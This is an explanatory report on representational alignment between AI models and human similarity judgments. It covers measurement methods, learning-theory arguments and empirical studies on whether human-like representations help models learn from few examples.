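# Whether human-like representations help AI systems learn from few examples and work with people

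## What it means for a model to represent the world as people do

Representational alignment is the degree to which a trained AI model and people treat the same pairs of things as similar or different. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers study it under several names. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists "model alignment" and "representational similarity" among them. Much of the interest comes from the practical claim that a model which organises the world roughly as people do should learn new tasks from fewer examples and be easier for people to work with. Judging that claim requires knowing what the resemblance consists of and how researchers measure it.

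### Representations and distances

A neural network that classifies images passes the pixel values through layers of units, and each unit produces a number called its activation. The list of activations in a layer is the model's representation of the image at that layer. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) uses the list from the last layer before the output, which has 4,096 numbers in the classifier VGG and 2,048 in ResNet. A list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 axes, so we can measure how close two images are in that space. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

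The distances between objects in a model's representation matter because the last step of a classifier is usually simple, and a simple rule gives nearby points nearly the same answer. Suppose a model places lemons close to tennis balls. A classifier trained on one lemon labelled as food will then tend to label tennis balls as food too. If the model places lemons close to oranges instead, the classifier will tend to label oranges as food, which is correct.

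In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) averaged a model's representations of each class into a single point, the class centre, and assigned each new input to the class whose centre it matched best. This simple rule came close to the accuracy of trained linear classifiers across vision, audio and language models. With one large vision model, it correctly classified 85.5% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

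They then rotated each class's cloud of points at random around its own centre. Accuracy rose to 100%, even though the size of every cloud and the distances between centres stayed the same. The errors had come from inputs whose points lay towards the centres of particular rival classes. These rivals tended to be related in meaning. In a language model, for example, the rivals of "cookie" included "food" and "delicious". What a model confuses and how it generalises therefore depend on the directions in which its representations lie from one another.

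### How researchers infer human representations

Psychologists can't read a list of numbers out of a person's head as they can from a model, so they infer how people represent things from similarity judgments, which are people's reports of how alike two things are. A participant might rate the similarity of two pictures on a scale, arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together, or pick the odd one out from a set of three, called a triplet.

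Each format has a drawback. Researchers who use ratings must assume that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Triplets avoid that problem, as Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, but the number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of pictures, while the number of pairs grows with the square. Arranging pictures is fast because one screen of 20 yields 190 distances at once, but a flat screen limits those distances to two dimensions.

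Multidimensional scaling turns judgments of similarity into a space. Davison's *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications* dates its first papers to 1938, but psychologists began to use it often only after Roger Shepard's *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962) and a 1964 paper by Kruskal. Shepard's computer program needed only the order of the similarities, from the pair people find most alike to the pair they find least alike. It searched for a layout of points, in as few dimensions as possible, in which more similar pairs lie closer together. Order alone can tightly constrain the positions because there are many more pairs than coordinates. For example, 120 pictures form 7,140 pairs, while a four-dimensional map of them has only 480 coordinates.

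Shepard later proposed a law that the tendency to extend a property from one thing to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them on such a map. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, trace this curve to the assumption that a learner who meets a first example takes it to lie inside some region of the space where the property holds, without knowing the region's location, size or shape. The farther another item is from the example, the fewer of the possible regions contain it, so the learner is less likely to extend the property to it.

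Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs. They told 2,406 participants that the animal, fruit or vegetable in one picture had a certain enzyme, invented for the study, and asked how likely the one in a second picture was to have it too. The answers correlated with similarity ratings from other participants at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables, and an exponential curve fitted both kinds of data well. Part of the drop is due to noise, since two random halves of the vegetable answers correlated at only 0.19. People therefore do generalise according to similarity, but loosely enough that other considerations may also matter.

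Two collections of human similarity judgments recur throughout the research on models. For one, Peterson and colleagues gathered six sets of 120 photographs each: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Online workers rated the similarity of every pair within a set from 0 to 10. Each pair received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 from more than 1,200 people. Averaging the ratings for each pair gives a 120 × 120 table for each set, called a similarity matrix.

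The other collection is THINGS, which covers 1,854 objects that have common English names and can be photographed. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, report 4.70 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 participants, after discarding about 15% of the responses for signs of carelessness. These choices cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so they fitted a statistical model that describes each object by 66 numbers and predicts the choice for any triplet. The similarity of two objects is the predicted probability that people would reject the third item, averaged over every possible third item.

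### Scoring a model against people

Suppose people rate how similar a lemon, an orange, a tennis ball and a bicycle are to one another, and a researcher computes cosine similarities between a model's representations of the same four things. Each set of numbers forms a 4 × 4 matrix. Each matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal only compares each object with itself, so the six pairs below contain all the information. The figures are invented.

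| Pair | People (0–10) | Rank | Model (cosine) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon, orange | 9 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 |
| lemon, tennis ball | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| orange, tennis ball | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| tennis ball, bicycle | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |
| lemon, bicycle | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| orange, bicycle | 0 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 |

The order differs in one place: the model has the lemon closer to the tennis ball than to the orange.

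Muttenthaler and colleagues use **odd-one-out accuracy** as their measure for THINGS. In each triplet, the model's odd one out is the item that remains after removing the pair with the highest cosine similarity. The score is the share of triplets in which people chose the same item. Four objects make four triplets. In the three that contain the bicycle, it is the odd one out for both people and the model. In the fourth, the odd one out is the tennis ball according to people's ratings and the orange according to the model's similarities. The score is therefore 3 out of 4, or 75%, where guessing would give 33%.

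**Triplet agreement** uses the same information to measure how often the model and people agree on whether one object is closer to a second object or to a third. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) use this measure in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. For n objects there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such questions, so the four objects here give 12. The model and people differ only on whether the lemon is closer to the orange or to the tennis ball, so they agree on 11 out of 12, or 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

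**Representational similarity analysis**, a technique from neuroscience, correlates the two columns of similarities. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. Two of the six ranks are off by one, so it is 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 0.94. Pearson correlation also uses the sizes of the numbers, and is 0.80. It is lower because people rated lemon and orange as far more similar than any other pair (a 9 against a 4), and the model's similarities show no such gap.

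One misplaced lemon yields a score of 75%, 92%, 0.94 or 0.80, depending on the measure, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it. The choice of measure can matter less for ranking models. Across the 491 vision models that Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared, Spearman correlation and triplet agreement were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.992 between them. The correlation between Pearson correlation and triplet agreement was lower, at 0.824.

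### The noise ceiling

No model could be expected to reach 75% on real THINGS triplets, because people disagree with one another. Cat, dog and candelabra have an obvious odd one out, but people differ over knife, table and candelabra. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement with people that one can expect of any model, given that disagreement. To estimate it, Hebart and colleagues showed the same 1,000 triplets to many participants and recorded the share who gave the most popular answer to each. If 15 of 25 people reject the candelabra, that triplet counts as 60%. The average was about 68%, and repeats with other triplets gave nearly the same figure. This is a slight overestimate, because it is always based on the most popular answer in the sample. With guessing at 33% and the ceiling near 67%, a model that scores 50% is about halfway between the two.

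When the same person saw the same triplet again shortly afterwards, consistency was much higher, about 86%. Memory may explain some of this, as only 16 to 20 other triplets came in between. Still, the difference suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from stable individual differences rather than carelessness. Mur and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found broad agreement among participants who arranged pictures of objects, but one participant sorted them by shape while the others went mostly by category. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. The THINGS instructions did not specify what should make an item odd, whereas *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026) describes separate triplet tasks for appearance, meaning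 and the settings in which objects occur. A model that matches people on these datasets matches an average across people, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths caution that this average may not describe any individual.

### Few-shot learning and the linear probe

Few-shot learning means learning a new class or task from a handful of labelled examples, or from one example per class in the one-shot case. Researchers usually test it by freezing a model after its main training, so that its representations no longer change, and fitting a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on top of them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths used logistic regression, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Their main test was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They fitted the probe on between 1 and 80 examples per class and tested it on the remaining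 pictures. In the one-shot case, the probe learns from 100 labelled pictures, and guessing scores 1%. Because the representations are fixed, differences in score between models reflect how each model's representations were already arranged.

(The phrase has a second use. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the name "linear probing" to fitting a linear map that brings a model's similarities closer to people's odd-one-out choices, which is a different exercise from learning new classes.)

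Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, worked out which layouts make few-shot learning easy. Their learner averages the few examples of each class into a prototype and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearer prototype. Several more elaborate rules did no better. The expected error falls as the centres of two classes move apart relative to the spread within each class, and it rises when the classes spread along the line joining their centres. It also falls when the spread covers many directions, because the quirks of one example are then unlikely to line up with those of the new picture. Their formula for the expected error closely matched the measured errors of a trained network.

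That formula depends on human judgment only through the classes, since people decided what counts as a coati or a bluebell. A layout could in principle separate the classes well and still put coatis beside bluebells.

### The claim and three views of it

Representational alignment differs from value alignment, which concerns whether an AI system pursues goals that people endorse. A model could group animals, tools and fruit exactly as people do and still serve a harmful purpose. However, Sucholutsky and Griffiths regard a shared way of representing the world as a precursor to expressing common values.

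This report examines the claim that models learn new tasks from fewer examples and interact with people more easily when their representations are more like people's. One view is that the resemblance itself helps, because human representations suit the world people live in and the tasks they set. Another is that good training produces both the resemblance and the skill, so making a model more human-like would add little. A third is that the value of the resemblance depends on the task and on which human trait the model matches.

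## The case that shared representations make each example worth more

Sucholutsky and Griffiths introduce the case for alignment by imagining a 16th-century alchemist meeting a 21st-century chemist. Both know the same materials well, but they represent them differently, so the alchemist would learn poorly from the chemist's demonstrations. Suppose the chemist drops a piece of gold into nitric acid and nothing happens. An alchemist who groups metals by colour might conclude that brass will survive too, but brass dissolves. A chemist who groups metals by how they react would correctly expect platinum to survive.

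A single example fits countless rules, so every learner needs something that favours some generalisations over others before there is enough data to choose between them. Machine-learning researchers call this an inductive bias. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that a human-like representation provides a good one, at least "to the extent that humans have accurate representations of the world".

### Why human similarity suits human classes

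People chose the classes used to label everyday pictures, so the argument works for these pictures even if people are wrong about the world. Words like "animal" and "tool" group things that people find alike, so near neighbours in a human similarity space usually share a label. In mathematical terms, the labels vary smoothly over the space. A learner with the same neighbours can therefore apply one example's label to many similar pictures with few errors.

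The table gives invented similarities between a shaggy dog, a wet seal, a shaggy rug and a shiny kettle for two models. One groups them roughly as people do, and the other by texture.

| Pair | Human-like space | Texture-based space |
|---|---|---|
| dog, seal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| rug, kettle | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| dog, rug | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| seal, kettle | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| dog, kettle | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| seal, rug | 0.2 | 0.2 |

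A teacher labels the dog "animal", and the learner extends the label to anything whose similarity to the dog is above 0.5. In the human-like space, the learner accepts the seal and rejects the rug and the kettle, so it gets all three right. In the texture-based space, it accepts the rug and rejects the seal, so it gets only the kettle right.

Extra labels don't always make up for a texture-based space. Suppose the teacher adds that the rug is not an animal and the seal is, and the learner gives the kettle the label of its nearest neighbour. In the texture-based space that neighbour is the seal, so the learner calls the kettle an animal, even with three labels. In the human-like space, it avoids this error with one.

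Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude from experiments on vision models that the broad organisation of human visual representations makes it easier to learn from few examples.

Things that people judge similar usually share a label, but not always. Whales look more like sharks than like cows, but zoologists class them with cows. People's similarity judgments also depend on context and on which item comes first in the comparison. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts how Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in 1977 for these reasons. Nosofsky replied in 1986 that distances predict both similarity judgments and classification well if one reweights the dimensions for each context. If Nosofsky is right, a human-like space still helps, but the learner must find out which dimensions matter for the task. A linear probe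 can do some of that reweighting, but it needs some labelled examples.

### Measuring the fit between a space and its labels

Learning theory has a measure for this kind of fit. A kernel is a function that returns a similarity for any two inputs, like the numbers in the table above. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, observe that the ideal kernel for a two-class task would return +1 for any pair from the same class and −1 for any pair from different classes. They treat the matrix of actual similarities and the matrix of ideal ones as two long lists of numbers, and take the cosine of the angle between them:

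ρ = ⟨K, Y⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖Y‖)

Here K is the matrix of similarities and Y is the matrix of +1s and −1s. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) improves the measure by first centring the representations on their average. With centring, ρ for the four pictures is 0.98 in the human-like space and 0.14 in the texture-based space.

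A high ρ guarantees that a good classifier exists. The classifier in the 2012 proof adds up a new input's similarities to the labelled inputs, counting similarities to one class as positive and to the other as negative. Its error rate is at most 1 − ρ/Γ, where Γ is 1 when similarities are spread evenly over the inputs and larger when a few inputs dominate. Cristianini and colleagues published a version of this result in 2001, but their proof contained an error. Γ is 1 in the example, so the error rate is at most 2% in the human-like space and at most 86% in the texture-based one. In tests on five datasets, the correlation between ρ and the accuracy of different kernels was between 0.94 and 0.998.

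This guarantee applies to learners with many labels, but the claim is about learners with few. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives how the error falls as examples accumulate. It splits a kernel into independent patterns, each with a strength η (its eigenvalue). After P examples, the learner has on average recovered a share Pη/(Pη + κ) of each pattern, where κ is the same for any two kernels with the same list of strengths. The learner therefore needs fewer examples to recover strong patterns.

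In the four-picture example, one pattern separates animals from objects and another separates shaggy things from smooth ones. The two spaces have the same strengths, but these belong to different patterns. The "animal or object" pattern is seven times as strong in the human-like space as in the texture-based space. By the time a learner in the human-like space has recovered half of that pattern, a learner in the texture-based space has recovered an eighth.

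Canatar and colleagues saw the same effect with handwritten digits. Their kernel's patterns had nearly the same strengths on two tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The labels for 0 and 1 followed the strong patterns more closely, and the error on that task fell faster as examples were added. A single alignment score is a coarse summary, though, and *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) points out that it leaves out how noise in the labels changes the balance between fitting too little and fitting too much.

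So far the theory relates a space to labels. It extends to people because ρ is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between a model and the labels can't exceed the angle between the model and people plus the angle between people and the labels. If people's similarities have an alignment of 0.9 with both the labels and the model's similarities, the model's alignment with the labels is at least 0.62. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) show in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* that, for suitably scaled representations, this kind of alignment is equivalent to agreement between distances, so the argument also covers comparisons of distances.

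The guarantee weakens quickly as the two alignments fall. When both are 0.7, the model may have no alignment with the labels. The converse doesn't hold either, because a model can fit the labels perfectly in a way that people don't use. Sucholutsky and Griffiths likewise conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for learning from limited data but not necessary.

### Learning as a noisy conversation

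Sucholutsky and Griffiths make the argument precise in another way, by treating learning as a conversation between a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob. Both have already seen n objects, and each has placed them in their own space. Alice then sees a new object that Bob can't see. She may only answer triplet questions about it, such as "Is it closer to the lemon than to the bicycle?", and Bob has to work out where it belongs among the objects he knows.

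Suppose first that the two spaces agree on every triplet. From each answer, Bob learns which side of the boundary midway between two known objects the new object lies on. There are about n²/2 pairs of known objects, each with its own boundary. In a space with d dimensions, these boundaries create a number of regions that grows as n^(2d). A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of regions that remain, so the number of answers Bob needs grows as the logarithm of the number of regions, or d log n. Sucholutsky and Griffiths take this result from work by Jamieson and Nowak.

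Now suppose the spaces differ, and let ε be the probability that a randomly chosen triplet has opposite answers in the two. (Triplet agreement, the alignment score from the previous section, is then 1 − ε.) Alice answers truthfully according to her own space, but from Bob's side a share ε of her answers are wrong. This is the same situation as sending bits down a telephone line that flips each bit with probability ε, which information theorists call a binary symmetric channel. The most information that one bit can carry over such a line is its capacity:

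C = 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

H measures how uncertain Bob is about whether a given answer has flipped. It is 0 when ε is 0 and rises to a maximum of 1 when ε is 0.5. Bob needs d log n useful bits, and each answer carries at most C = 1 − H(ε) of them. The number of triplets he needs therefore grows at least as fast as d log n / (1 − H(ε)), which is the paper's central proposition. The table shows what this implies for 120 pictures in four dimensions, where d log₂ n is about 28 (leaving out a constant factor).

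| Flip rate ε | Capacity | Cost multiplier | Triplets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 233 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 34 | 951 |
| 0.5 | 0 | unbounded | no number is enough |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 52 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

A model that disagrees with people on 30% of triplets would need more than four times as many examples as one that disagrees on 10%.

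In the lower rows, Alice's answers are no better than coin tosses at ε = 0.5 and wrong nine times out of ten at ε = 0.9. A student who knows that ε is 0.9 can reverse each answer and be right nine times out of ten. By the paper's theorem, of two students, the one whose flip rate is farther from 0.5 needs fewer triplets. Few-shot performance plotted against alignment should therefore form a U, with the worst results in the middle. Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for that shape among 491 vision models.

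The theorem applies to labels because each label is equivalent to a set of triplets, so a student who needs fewer triplets also needs fewer labels. In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the example of a picture that might show a zebra, a tiger or a horse. The label "zebra" provides two triplets: the picture is closer to the typical zebra than to the typical tiger, and closer to the typical zebra than to the typical horse.

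Sucholutsky and Griffiths define adversarial examples, which are inputs that mislead a model, as the objects on which teacher and student disagree most. In the same framework, the expected disagreement on these objects rises with ε instead of following a U-shaped curve.

### How well the conversation fits real learning

Bob never sees the new object, but a model in a few-shot test is given the picture and lacks only its label. The analogy still holds if the object hidden from Bob corresponds to the class rather than the picture. From its first labelled picture of a coati, a model has to work out where the centre of the class "coati" lies, which is how Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe few-shot learning.

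The theorem compares two lower bounds, which weakens the argument. The formula gives the fewest triplets Bob could possibly need, and a higher minimum for one student doesn't prove that this student actually needs more. Information theory partly answers this objection, because clever encoding of long messages can get as close to capacity as desired. But nobody designs photograph labels as an error-correcting code, and five labels make a short message. The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because cruder methods give a similar curve. If Bob takes a majority vote among independent answers that bear on the same point, the number he needs grows as 1/(0.5 − ε)², and the multiplier in the table grows at the same rate near ε = 0.5.

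The formula also treats flips as independent, but in a real space they come in clumps. One misplaced object spoils many of the triplets that involve it, and asking the same question twice gives the same wrong answer. Suppose Bob's space matches Alice's except on dog breeds, which account for a fifth of all triplets and where their agreement is at chance. His average flip rate is 0.1. If he knows where he is unreliable, he can ignore that fifth, and the number of answers he needs rises by a factor of only 1.25, compared with 1.9 for scattered flips. But no number of answers will teach him a new breed. Clumping therefore reduces the number of answers needed for most tasks but makes a few tasks impossible to learn, and a single alignment score can't show which ones. On the other hand, many flips probably concern close calls, such as whether a knife is more like a table or a candelabra, and a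 wrong answer there moves the new object only slightly.

The left arm of the U is harder to justify, because it requires Bob to know that Alice's answers are inverted. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) analysed a naive student who takes every answer at face value. That student keeps a share 1 − ε of the correct information, which is 90% at ε = 0.1, 50% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.9. The usefulness of Alice's answers to such a student therefore falls steadily as ε rises, instead of following a U.

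Bob could detect the inversion by having Alice answer only five triplets about objects he already knows and counting how many of her answers match his own space. If the flip rate is either 0.1 or 0.9, the majority will show him which it is over 99% of the time. Few-shot tests don't include this warm-up, but a linear probe can do something similar because it learns from the labels whether a feature counts for or against a class. A rule that assigns each picture to the nearest class centre can't, because it always treats closeness as a sign of shared class.

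It is also doubtful that a real model could be inverted in this sense. Four items can be: if the dog and the seal are at opposite corners of a square and the rug and the kettle are at the other two, each animal is nearer to both objects than to the other animal. But for two groups of m items, the average squared distance between the groups can't fall below (m − 1)/m of the average squared distance within them. That limit is one half for pairs but 99% for groups of 100, so a model could place a hundred dogs only very slightly farther from one another than from a hundred tools. For a related reason, centred kernel alignment runs only from 0 to 1, so the kernel theory has a worst case but no inverted case.

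The best defence of the left arm is that models with low alignment may contain the information people use in a form that raw distances don't show, so they needn't be inverted to learn well. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that a learned linear map can bring many poorly aligned vision models closer to human judgments, and a linear probe may be able to compensate for misleading distances in much the same way. This would explain why some unaligned models learn quickly, but it differs from the theorem's explanation.

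The claim that alignment helps depends only on flip rates between 0 and 0.5, where the better-aligned model does better under both the proposition and the naive student, so it doesn't need the left arm.

### Labels that carry similarities

If a human-like space lets a system learn from fewer examples because it already contains information about how things relate, a teacher should be able to supply the same information with each example. Soft labels do this. Whereas a hard label names one class, such as "dog", a soft label spreads probability over several, so an example might be labeled as most likely a dog but possibly a wolf or a coyote.

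Sucholutsky and colleagues counted the triplets that each kind of label provides. For n pictures and k classes, hard labels provide n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k) triplets and soft labels provide kn(k + n − 2)/2. With one picture for each of 10 classes, hard labels provide 180 triplets and soft labels 900, out of 3,420 possible triplets among the pictures and class centres. With one picture for each of 100 classes, hard labels provide 19,800 and soft labels 990,000, out of 3.9 million. The hard labels' share falls from about 5% to 0.5%, while the soft labels' share stays near 25%. The two kinds provide comparable numbers of triplets when there are many examples of a few classes, so soft labels have an advantage mainly in few-shot learning.

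Their experiments support the direction of this prediction but give weaker evidence for the reason behind it. They used several kinds of label to train image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured error by cross-entropy, where lower is better and a uniform guess scores 2.30.

| Labels used in training | 8 pictures per class | 80 pictures per class |
|---|---|---|
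| Hard labels | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| Soft labels from the votes of about 50 people per picture | 2.15 | 1.67 |
| Soft labels from people's ratings of every class | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Hard labels softened by a formula (stronger setting) | 2.13 | 1.71 |
| Labels based on how typical people found each picture | 2.25 | 2.10 |

Human soft labels did better than hard ones, as the theory predicts. But the formula did nearly as well as the best human labels, even though it moves the same amount of probability to every wrong class and so contains no information about which classes are alike. Much of the gain in these tests must therefore come from spreading probability across classes at all, which discourages overconfidence. The typicality labels, which also came from people, did worse than hard labels. Information about which classes people find similar may matter more under distribution shift, since the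 advantage of soft labels over hard ones grew as the test pictures became less like the training pictures.

### Matching whole systems of concepts

A learner still gets soft labels one example at a time, but some psychologists argue that it can learn more from shared structure, because the pattern of similarities among many concepts can identify each one without any labels. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) points out that cats and dogs appear in similar sentences and also in similar scenes. A learner who knew the words only from text and the objects only from pictures could in principle pair them by finding the matching for which the similarities among the words best agree with the similarities among the objects.

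Roads and Love tested whether enough information exists for this. They built one space from a large body of text and another from images, tried thousands of ways of pairing the concepts, and checked whether the two matrices agreed better when more of the pairs were correct. The correlation was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but it rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Ordinary supervised learning needs more labels as the number of concepts grows, but here each added concept makes the others easier to place. Mistakes also tend to be between similar concepts, since swapping two from the same group, such as two fruits, reduced the agreement only about an eighth as much as swapping a fruit with a musical instrument. One weakness is that most of the analysis used images that people had already annotated with object names, so some human structure was present from the start.

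Aho, Roads and Love (2022), in *System alignment supports cross-domain learning and zero-shot generalisation*, tested whether people learn faster when two systems match. Participants learned which of six houses on a map belonged to each of six cartoon monsters, which varied in body colour and in the angle of the stripes in their eye. For one group, the positions of the houses matched the monsters' features, so that a bluer monster might live farther to the right. For the other group, the researchers assigned the houses at random. They analysed answers from 443 people.

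The group with random houses needed five rounds to reach the level that the other group reached in two. When shown a new monster and two new houses, participants with the mirrored map chose the correct house 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the researchers decided which group got the matching structure, the experiment shows that the match caused the faster learning, which a comparison of existing models can't show. However, the effect was modest, and the experiment tested people matching two simple systems rather than an AI model whose representations match people's.

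The result is also a reason not to take the communication game too literally. Random houses correspond roughly to ε = 0.5, where the game predicts that no number of answers will be enough. The participants learned anyway, because they could memorise the six pairs one by one. A shared structure reduces the number of examples needed, but a learner without one can fall back on memorising. No group received an inverted map, so the experiment didn't test the left arm of the U.

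*Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children's early concepts* (Aho, Roads and Love, 2023) reports simulations of early word learning. Artificial agents that knew a handful of words had to pair two new words with two new objects, using only similarities to what they already knew. They were right more than 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They did even better when the words they knew were ones children learn early, which tend to have many close neighbours.

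Roads and Love attribute the match between text and images to both reflecting the same world. If they are right, a model trained on enough data about that world could develop a human-like structure without anyone intending it.

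## The case that human-likeness is a by-product of good training

The data that gives a model a human-like structure may also make it learn quickly. Alignment and few-shot ability would then rise together without either causing the other, just as shoe size and reading skill rise together in children because both increase with age.

### Three causal pictures

At least three causal pictures would make human-like models the better few-shot learners on average.

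Human-like representations may cause a model to learn better from few examples, because it can generalise more from each label when its representations are organised like people's. If so, making a model's representations more human-like while changing nothing else should let it learn from fewer examples.

A model's training data and its objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the share of correct labels) may cause both its human-likeness and its ability to learn from few examples. A model trained on a billion varied photographs might represent lemons as similar to oranges, and also learn new fruits quickly, because it captures what the world looks like. Moving its representations closer to people's would then raise its alignment score but leave its learning unchanged.

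Another possibility is that pressure to learn quickly causes alignment with human representations. People constantly learn new categories and rules from a few examples, and their representations may be structured as they are because that structure makes this possible. If so, training a model to learn quickly should make it more human-like, even if the training uses no human similarity judgments.

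More than one of these views can be true. The by-product view needs evidence that ordinary training choices, or the need to learn quickly, are enough to make a model human-like.

### Which vision models resemble people

Muttenthaler and colleagues studied what affects vision models' alignment with people by comparing models that differed in as few respects as possible. They measured alignment by odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS. ResNet-50 models trained with different objectives scored very differently. Different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same, even though their ImageNet accuracy varied widely, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.099.

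That counts against the simplest version of the by-product view, in which a better model is automatically more human-like. Some objectives even raise accuracy while lowering human-likeness, or the reverse. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn without labels, by pulling together the representations of two altered copies of the same picture and pushing those of different pictures apart. They agreed with people more than Barlow Twins and VICReg, which only pull copies together, but were less accurate on ImageNet.

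Training data mattered more than model size. After Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map to human choices, models trained on captioned pictures agreed with people on 60–61.5% of triplets, as did one trained on the very large labelled collection JFT-3B. Models trained on ImageNet did worse. But results varied little across captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, so the researchers doubted that still more data would close the gap to the ceiling of about 67%.

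Similarity judgments don't show how people learn, so Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) gave people and 86 models the same learning problems in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. In one task, 91 people looked at 120 photographs of objects, one at a time, and decided which of two dinosaurs would want each object as a gift. The dinosaurs' tastes followed a hidden rule, such as whether the object was metallic. In the other, 82 people chose the more valuable of two objects on each of 60 trials, and the values followed the same kind of rule. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalise. After every trial, the researchers fitted a simple linear learner to each model's representations of the examples so far and measured how well it predicted each person's next choice.

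All but one of the models predicted people better than chance. The best seven in the dinosaur task and the best six in the value task were versions of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions. Among the vision models, how well a model predicted people correlated with its number of training images (0.52) and its size (0.48). The result for size contradicts what Muttenthaler and colleagues found. Demircan and colleagues suggest this is because their tasks demand more of a representation. The larger models may also have seen more images, and Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate such factors.

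One of their comparisons comes close to an experiment. Other researchers had trained the same architectures on the same captioned pictures with CLIP's objective, with SimCLR's, and with both together. At every model size, CLIP's objective gave a better fit to people than SimCLR's, and the combination did best. Accuracy on the tasks themselves followed the same order, so changing the objective improved both human-likeness and learning, as we would expect if the two had a shared cause.

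One result from the same comparison is puzzling if alignment is what improved learning. The rules of the tasks came from dimensions that Hebart and colleagues had derived from people's odd-one-out choices, and the SimCLR models were closer to those dimensions than the CLIP models were. The CLIP models, which learned better, were therefore further from human similarity judgments on this measure, though closer to people's choices during learning.

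CLIP's advantage is also hard to attribute to good training rather than imitation, because people write captions, and a model that learns to match pictures to captions picks up human categories from them. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from pictures alone. They tested how well a linear map from each model's representations predicted brain activity in people looking at photographs. The average correlation was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it, and it reached half of its final value about 2% of the way through training. Among four sizes trained on the same data, the largest scored about a tenth higher than the smallest. They also trained otherwise identical models on 10 million ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope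 images of cells, and found that the type of image affected the resemblance to brain activity.

Because Raugel and colleagues chose the data and training, their experiment shows that these cause models to resemble the brain. They did not test whether the same data and training improve few-shot learning, so the experiment covers only half of the shared-cause explanation.

### Language models

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied 77 open models to find what makes a model's representations human-like. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two concepts is more similar to a third, using 128 concepts from the THINGS database, such as lion, banjo and car. From the answers they built a 30-dimensional map for each model, then rotated and scaled it to fit a map based on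 human choices as closely as possible.

Many ingredients individually correlated with a better fit. The correlation was 0.45 for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.33 for the amount of training text, but neither added predictive power in a regression that included all the ingredients. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, which is further training in following users' requests. Wider layers and the ability to take in longer texts also predicted a better fit. Training on images as well as text predicted a worse one, though few models in the sample had such training.

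Instruction tuning may partly improve models' performance on the test rather than their representations. Studdiford and colleagues inferred similarities from models' answers, and a model that follows instructions badly may answer poorly even if it represents the concepts well.

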